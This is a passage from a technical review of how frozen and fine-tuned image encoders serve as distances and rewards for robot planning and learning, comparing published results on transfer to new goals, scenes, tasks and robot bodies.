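Planners can also replace the embedding distance with a learned estimate of the steps remaining, such as the output of Singh's network. Sommer and Schilling trained a directed version on LeWorldModel and on PLDM, another world model that trains its own encoder. For TwoRoom goals 100 steps away, this replacement raised a cross-entropy planner's success from 13 to 73 per cent on LeWorldModel, but on PLDM success went from 52 to 49 per cent. A learned planner using the same estimate on PLDM reached 94 per cent, so the search method can also limit how much a better estimate helps.

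In *Manipulate by Seeing*, Wang, Dasari and colleagues (2023) learned a distance for a real robot arm. They started from R3M's weights but trained the encoder further, together with a transition model, so the encoder was not frozen while they learned the distance. People recorded the demonstrations using a hand-held grabber with a camera attached, and the robot later used the same kind of grabber.

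Their loss compares actions rather than frames. At each moment in a demonstration, the transition model predicts the embeddings that would follow the person's action and 4,096 other actions from the data. Training brings the embedding predicted for the person's action closer to the goal than those predicted for the other actions. If a person reaches for an object before pushing it, the distance to the goal should fall during the reach, even if the image looks less like the goal. The planner can then choose one action at a time without predicting the whole sequence.

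In 20 trials per task, the arm succeeded more often than a policy trained by behaviour cloning:

| Task | Learned distance | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Push an object to a target | 85% | 70% |
| Pick up and place an object | 60% | 30% |
| Open a door | 55% | 40% |
| Turn a knob | 40% | 20% |

In another task, the arm had to push an object round an obstacle. It succeeded in 95 per cent of trials with the learned distance and 90 per cent with an offline reinforcement learning method, which also learns to score actions. Behaviour cloning failed in every trial because its policy averaged the left and right routes and pushed straight ahead.

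The starting weights still mattered after the extra training. When the researchers started from a network trained to classify photographs instead of R3M, success at pushing fell from 90 to 40 per cent. They did not test the distances of an unchanged R3M encoder, so the results do not show how much the extra training improved them.

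## Transfer to new tasks, scenes and robots

Many corrections to embedding distance need recordings from the place where the robot will work. For example, fine-tuning LIV on a simulated kitchen raised its planning success there from 1.3 to 20 per cent. A frozen encoder is most convenient when it needs no such recordings, and whether it needs them depends on how well its distances work in settings outside its training data.

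A setting can be new in four ways. For a system built to lift a red block off one table, they are:

- **New goal:** a photograph of the same block in a different place on the same table.
- **New scene:** a different table, camera, light or arrangement of obstacles.
- **New task:** a different kind of change, such as opening a drawer.
- **New body:** a different robot, or a robot arm in place of the human hands in the pretraining videos.

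A setting can also be new to one part of the system and familiar to another:

| Test | New to the encoder | New to the policy or world model |
|---|---|---|
| VIP on a real arm, by Ma and colleagues | Body and scene | Positions of objects |
| DINO-WM on unseen configurations, by Zhou and colleagues | Simulated scenes | Wall layouts, block shapes or number of particles |
| Fine-tuned reward models, by Roy and colleagues | Three tasks | No policy or world model |

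### New goals in a known scene

With a frozen encoder, changing the goal only requires encoding another photograph, but the planner still has to reach that goal. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel-v1*, retrained DINO-WM on the PushT block-pushing task. Planning succeeded 94 per cent of the time when the goals came from expert recordings, but only 12 per cent when they came from recordings of random movement, although the block, pusher and background were the same.

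The transition model is the more likely cause of the drop, because it had learned from expert pushing, while DINOv2 had not trained on either set of images. The test does not rule out the possibility that the distance ranks plans less well for the random goals.

### From human video to a real arm

VIP's encoder learned from videos of human hands, so using it to reward a robot arm requires transfer to a new body as well as a new scene. Ma and colleagues tested it on a Franka arm with one fixed camera at the edge of a table. The tasks may have been less new, since people often close drawers and fold cloth in everyday videos. A person guided the arm through 20 demonstrations of each task except closing a drawer, which had 10 demonstrations and 20 failed attempts, making it harder to learn.

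The policies learned only from these recordings. Behaviour cloning, which simply copies the recorded movements, gives them all the same weight. The alternative weights each movement by e^(τR), where R is the VIP reward and τ sets how strongly the reward affects the weight. With τ = 1, a movement that brings the embedding 1 unit closer to the goal gets a weight of 2.72, and one that takes it 1 unit further away gets 0.37. With τ = 0.1, which Ma and colleagues used for every task except the drawer, the weights would be 1.11 and 0.90.

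Each figure below is the success rate over 10 trials. In the last column, the encoder and policy trained together from scratch.

| Task | VIP, weighted | VIP, copying | R3M, weighted | R3M, copying | From scratch, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Push a bottle | 90% | 50% | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| Put a toy melon on a plate | 60% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
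| Fold a towel | 90% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Weighting by VIP's reward raised the number of successes from 13 to 34 in 40 trials, with the same features and recordings. VIP's distance therefore contained useful information about progress on a robot arm, even though VIP was trained on videos of human hands. When the weighted policy failed with the melon, the gripper had still grasped it, whereas the other policies often pushed it against the edge of the plate.

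R3M's reward also helped with the two simpler tasks, and it improved drawer closing more than VIP's did. R3M's failures on the melon and towel tasks are harder to interpret because R3M supplied both the reward and the policy's input. Ma and colleagues did not combine VIP's reward with R3M's features, which would have shown whether R3M's reward or its features caused the failures.

Policies failed in every trial when they used a VIP encoder that had been trained from scratch on the task's recordings and then frozen. The robot's safety checks stopped most of these trials. Freezing therefore did not make up for the lack of broad pretraining. But the policies also failed when they were trained only to copy the recorded actions, so the encoder may have been a poor input to the policy rather than a poor source of rewards.

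These experiments could not reveal much about reward hacking, because the robot never explored in search of a higher reward. The reward could have favoured bad movements in the failed drawer attempts, but the weighted policy still closed the drawer every time. However, people chose those failures, so they may not include the high-scoring failures that reinforcement learning would search for.

Ma and colleagues made the goal by averaging the embeddings of the last frames of all the demonstrations, so it came from the same camera, robot and table as the images it was compared with. They acknowledge that they tested VIP only with goals from the robot's own setting. A phone photograph, or a picture of a person finishing the task, might not work as well.

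### Fourteen encoders as rewards for exploring robots

The reward must be more reliable when a policy explores. *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 released encoders on 21 simulated manipulation tasks. The encoders stayed frozen, and none had been trained on images from the simulators.

The reward compared each attempt with one expert demonstration instead of a single goal image. An algorithm matched the frames of the two recordings to minimize the total embedding distance between them, and a smaller total earned a higher reward. The success rates therefore do not apply directly to goal-image rewards, although both kinds of reward depend on distances between embeddings from a frozen encoder.

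R3M was the best of the 14 encoders for behaviour cloning but the second worst as a reward, where its success rate was 25 per cent. MAE's success rate was close to zero. With MAE, a frame from one recording was about equally similar to every frame of another recording of the same task, so the reward contained almost no information about progress. Encoders such as DINO and MoCo v2, which are trained to give different views of the same photograph similar embeddings, produced better rewards.

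Hu and colleagues also looked for a quick way to predict which encoders would work. For behaviour cloning in a simulated kitchen, a good predictor was how accurately a linear layer could read the positions of the robot and objects from the embedding. For rewards, a good predictor was how accurately an encoder classified ordinary photographs by finding the nearest labelled embeddings. Among encoders pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.91 with success as a reward. Both the nearest-neighbour classifier and the reward use unmodified distances between embeddings.

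### New walls, block shapes and quantities

Zhou and colleagues tested DINO-WM in three simulated settings that differed from its training data. In the first, the transition model learned from recordings with many wall and door positions, then had to plan with new ones. In the second, it trained on four block shapes and had to push two others. In the third, it trained on about a hundred particles and had to gather fewer than half as many into a square. The last column gives the distance from the target shape, so lower is better.

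| Model | New wall layouts | New block shapes | Fewer particles (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 82% | 34% | 0.63 |
| DINOv2 single vector | 64% | 18% | 1.36 |
| R3M | 40% | 16% | 1.12 |
| ResNet-18 | 40% | 14% | 0.98 |
| DreamerV3 | 76% | 18% | 1.53 |
| IRIS | 6% | 14% | 0.86 |

Both the frozen encoder and the trained transition model had to generalise. With a new wall layout, DINOv2's features had to show where the door was, and the transition model had to predict that the agent would stop at the wall and pass through the door. A failure in either lowers the success rate. Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor results with new blocks to the difficulty of inferring a new shape's physical properties, which would be a prediction problem. Testing this explanation would require a control like Zhang and Li's, which uses real outcomes instead of predicted ones.

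These results are not directly comparable with DINO-WM's 96 per cent on a fixed wall and 90 per cent on the original T-shaped block, because the training data also changed. The model for the T-shaped block learned from noisy replays of expert pushing, whereas the model for new shapes learned from random movement, so some of the drop from 90 to 34 per cent may come from worse training data. The wall comparison is skewed the other way, because the model for new layouts had 10,240 recordings and the fixed-wall model had 1,920. ResNet-18 improved from 12 per cent on the fixed wall to 40 per cent on new layouts, probably because of the extra data.

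Pretraining on photographs made little difference on the wall test. DreamerV3, which learned its encoder from the simulator's recordings alone, finished only 6 points behind DINO-WM. DINO-WM had a larger lead with new shapes and fewer particles. Zhou and colleagues suggest that patch features help with particles because a small square of the image can look familiar even when the number of particles has changed.

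### New tasks with the same robot

Comparisons between released encoders usually mix the effects of training method, data and network. Roy and colleagues isolated the effect of training method by fine-tuning one image-and-text network, SigLIP2, with several training objectives on the same 132 expert recordings from MetaWorld. They tested on three tasks left out of training, which were button pressing, drawer opening and door opening. The robot and simulator were the same as in training, so this tested transfer to new tasks. The goals were written instructions.

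In the first test, each model scored 10,000 pairs of moments per task from random and poor attempts. A model was correct on a pair when it gave the higher score to the moment with the higher true reward, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The second test measured value-order correlation on expert recordings, where 100 is perfect time order, 0 is no relation and −100 is reverse order. Its figures below use scores averaged over three cameras.

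| Training objective | Average pair accuracy | Order: button | Order: drawer | Order: door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 46.9% | −56 | −29 | 12 |
| R3M | 66.4% | 87 | 87 | 14 |
| VIP, with language goals | 58.1% | 68 | 78 | −31 |
| LIV | 52.1% | 43 | 80 | −1 |
| Triplet loss | 68.9% | 95 | 90 | 7 |

The triplet loss had the highest average accuracy. It requires a later frame to match the instruction better than an earlier one by a set margin, and it has the same form as the loss for the adapter that corrected maze distances.

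No objective produced scores that tracked progress well in door opening. Roy and colleagues attribute this to the task having several steps. That can't be the whole explanation, because drawer opening also requires the arm to reach a handle and then move it, and most of the models tracked that well. The R3M and triplet models still ranked about 65 per cent of door-opening pairs correctly, so a reward can be better than chance at comparing arbitrary moments and still give poor guidance along a successful attempt.

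These results cannot be used to rank the released R3M, VIP and LIV encoders, because Roy and colleagues started every model from SigLIP2 and trained it on MetaWorld. They tested VIP's objective with written goals, although it was designed for goal images. They also simplified R3M's language scoring and had to lower the learning rate for LIV because its training was unstable. They scored recordings but did not train any policies on the rewards.

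### Changed cameras, lighting and clutter

Even a small change in the scene after the goal photograph was taken can affect the reward. Suppose the objects contribute 4 units to the embedding distance at the start and none once the task is finished. If nothing else has changed, the total VIP reward for success is 4. Now suppose the lighting has changed since the photograph and contributes 10 units in a perpendicular direction of the embedding space. The distance falls from √(4² + 10²), or about 10.8, to 10, so success earns only about 0.8. If the lighting contribution rises to 11 during the attempt, the embedding distance ends higher than it started and the reward is about −0.2, even though the robot completed the task.

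No published work seems to have tested the released VIP or LIV rewards under deliberately changed lighting or clutter. But camera position clearly matters. In the simulated kitchen, VIP's agreement with a hand-written reward depended on the camera view. Roy and colleagues found a similar problem when they fine-tuned SigLIP2 with VIP's image and language losses together. On button pressing, the time-order score was −21 from one camera and 57 and 64 from the other two, even though training had mixed all three views.

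Other learned rewards are also sensitive to the camera. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) scored the same simulated attempts from a second viewpoint, which changed ReWiND's rewards by 18.5 per cent and those of the paper's own model, DiTaR, by 3.2 per cent. In one example with a zoomed camera, rewards from another model, VIPER, changed by 314 per cent. None of these models uses distance to a goal embedding, so the figures do not measure how much VIP's rewards would change.

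Most of the evidence on DINO features comes from planning with DINO-WM, and it is mixed. *JEPA-Bisim* found that changed backgrounds and moving distractors made DINO-WM much less reliable in a simple maze. It also found that the direction in which DINOv2's features varied most for a maze image mainly reflected the background and layout.

A static background adds the same amount to every candidate plan's squared distance, so it should not by itself change which plan DINO-WM selects. The failures therefore suggest that the background also altered the features of the ball, or that unfamiliar features caused bad predictions.

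*JEPA-Bisim* aims to make planning less sensitive to changed backgrounds by training a second encoder on top of the frozen one. Training pushes the distance between two states towards γ times the distance between their predicted next states. If two images differ only in their background, and their distance d stays the same at the next step, training pushes towards d = γd. With γ below 1, this holds only if d is 0, so training pushes the background out of the embedding. A lasting difference in the ball's position could disappear in the same way, so the method also penalises embeddings that vary too little. With the second encoder, planning was more robust to changed backgrounds and distractors in both the maze and PushT.

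The PushT results in *stable-worldmodel-v1* look much worse for DINO-WM than they are. Maes and colleagues list success rates of 4 to 20 per cent after various changes beside a rate of 94 per cent without any. The later *stable-worldmodel* paper gives many of the same figures but an unchanged baseline of only 20 per cent, probably because the goals in these tests did not come from expert recordings:

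| Change | DINO-WM | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 51% |
| Block colour | 18% | 22% |
| Background colour | 10% | 6% |
| Pusher size | 4% | 22% |
| Block shape | 8% | 12% |

Changing the block's colour lowered DINO-WM's success by only 2 points from this baseline, but the baseline was already so low that it had little room to fall. Changing an object's size or shape also changes how it moves when pushed, so those rows test the transition model as well as the encoder.

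*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) reports a more favourable result on a simulated cube task. DINO-WM stayed close to its normal success rate when the colours, cube size, background or camera angle changed. LeWorldModel, whose encoder was trained only on recordings from the simulator, dropped to nearly the success rate of random actions when the background or camera angle changed. This agrees with the background result on PushT and suggests that pretraining on varied photographs helps. But random actions solved the cube task 48 per cent of the time, so its success rates are less sensitive to errors.

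Clutter can also make the transition model fail. In *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025), DINO-WM predicted real scenes accurately within the range of its training data, but its predictions became much worse when a cardboard box, a kettle and a pressure cooker appeared. The paper's method uses a vision-language model to find objects that appear in the first image but not in the predicted ones, then edits them out of the input. DINOv2 had probably trained on many photographs of similar objects, but the transition model had not learned to predict scenes containing them.

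A trained policy can sometimes ignore changes in clutter or lighting, but a fixed distance cannot. In *The Temporal Trap* (2025), a real robot arm learned to push a cube into an outline from 20 demonstrations. When clutter was added or the lighting changed, a policy using DINO's single vector often moved almost at random, while one that learned how to combine patch features completed every test. The patch features contained enough information for the task, but the policy had to learn which patches to use, whereas DINO-WM's cost gives every patch the same weight.

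### Using the robot's own successes as goals

*Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* avoids much of the transfer problem by taking its goals from the robot's own workplace. It stores the embeddings of the final frames of successful demonstrations and compares each new attempt with the nearest ones. If d is the average squared distance to the k nearest successes, the score is

s = e^(−d/τ),

where τ here sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The robot receives the score only at the end of an attempt. An optional version takes the lowest score over the last few frames, so that a brief resemblance to success earns little.

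Storing successes separately avoids a weakness of VIP's averaged goal. Suppose one number in the embedding is 0 when the cube is in a container on the left and 10 when it is in a container on the right. The averaged goal is 5, so a cube dropped on the table halfway between the containers could match it exactly. With separate examples, that cube would still be 5 units from the nearest success.

The reward encoder would stay fixed during training. In the first planned version, the existing policy and its visual encoder remain frozen, and reinforcement learning trains only a second network that makes limited corrections to the arm's movements. If a later version trains the whole policy, the reward will use a separate frozen copy of the encoder.

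*Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* proposes a reward but reports no results from training on it. The existing policy, trained only by imitation on 245 demonstrations, put a cube in a container in 28 of 50 trials. A new task would need its own set of successful endings, so the reward would not be zero-shot even if the encoder were reused.

The planned tests vary lighting, viewpoint and object appearance, and include near misses such as a cube held above the container or left beside it. The target is to accept at most 2 per cent of failures while recognising at least 90 per cent of successes. During training, people will also check outcomes separately, without feeding their judgements back into the reward.
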